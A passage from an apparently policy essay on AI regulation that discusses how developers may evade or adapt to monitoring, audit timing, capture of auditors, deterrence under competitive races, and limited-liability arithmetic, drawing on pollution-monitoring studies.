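Lawmakers would have to decide how much monitoring is enough, which is hard when methods change every few months. If they require too little, developers will monitor too little. But Arlen and Kraakman point out that even a badly specified duty will produce some monitoring, while ordinary liability may produce none.

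### How developers adapt when someone is watching

A developer can lower its chance of being caught by changing what there is to find. Managers who know that the state can subpoena their messages may discuss a risky release by phone, and lawyers may advise the company to make vaguer promises. The company may also let fewer employees see test results, so that fewer people could report a problem.

Some of these changes have legitimate reasons, such as restricting access to test results to make them harder for spies to steal. But the changes can also make the company less safe, since a researcher who can't see a colleague's results won't notice if they are alarming. A regulator can limit the damage by requiring managers to record in writing why they made certain decisions, such as waiving a test, and by penalizing a missing record as a violation in itself.

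Companies may also behave better only while someone is watching. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency measures particle pollution at many sites once every six days, and it publishes the schedule a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. There was no gap at sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when the agency retired a monitor. Zou also found that local governments were 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning on a monitored day, so officials seem to have helped coordinate the cuts.

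The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it rose above 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, which is when cheating mattered. There was almost no gap when the county's air had been clean. Likewise, an auditor who visits an AI developer on an announced date may see normal behavior at a careful company and unusually good behavior at one close to breaking a rule.

Unannounced or continuous checks would make this harder. Daily pollution monitoring costs roughly $41,000 a year per site at early 1990s prices, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every six days. A developer that already logs its agents automatically might spend very little more to let an auditor choose which days to examine.

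A company can also try to win over the people who monitor it. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, examines Chinese cities that signed contracts with the firms running their air quality monitors. Air pollution dropped noticeably around the time they signed. An AI developer could similarly give valuable consulting work to its auditor, and a ban on payments for the audit itself would not prevent that.

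### Developers that the theory does not fit

Becker's rule assumes that a company knows when it is breaking the law and compares the gain with the expected penalty. A developer that doesn't believe in catastrophic risk may still respond to a fine, just as a driver who thinks a speed limit is silly may slow down near a camera. But it is more likely to treat safety tests as paperwork, interpret its promises loosely, and overlook signs of danger, and a penalty can't deter violations that the developer doesn't recognize.

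Many people also obey laws because they think it is right, or because they would be ashamed to be caught. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, argue that liability can strengthen such norms by expressing society's condemnation, but that strengthening norms also requires reliable detection. If developers often break safety rules and nobody finds out, their employees may conclude that the rules don't matter.

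A race between developers can make the gain from a violation very large. If a company thinks releasing a model first is worth $5 billion and has a 30% chance of having to pay a penalty, the penalty would have to be almost $17 billion to deter it. A company that expects to fail if it falls behind may ignore even a penalty that large, because it would have little to lose. Some executives may also believe that a less careful rival will win if they slow down, and so feel justified in skipping a precaution.

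Better detection can reduce the competitive pressure to skip tests if it covers every competitor. One benefit of skipping a test is a lead over companies that run theirs. A developer has less reason to fear falling behind by running the test if it trusts the regulator to catch rivals that don't. It has less assurance of this when a leading rival works in a country that doesn't enforce similar rules.

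Finally, a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose that a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm to society is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. If it thinks only about money, it will refuse to spend $1 billion on a precaution that would remove the risk, although the precaution would save society ten times its cost. Making the developer liable for more after a disaster would not change its decision, because it could not pay the extra amount.

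A penalty imposed before the disaster can change that decision, since the developer can still pay it. The precaution becomes worthwhile for the developer if skipping it adds at least $500 million to its expected losses. That requires a penalty of about $1.7 billion if the chance of having to pay is 30%, or about $560 million if it is 90%.
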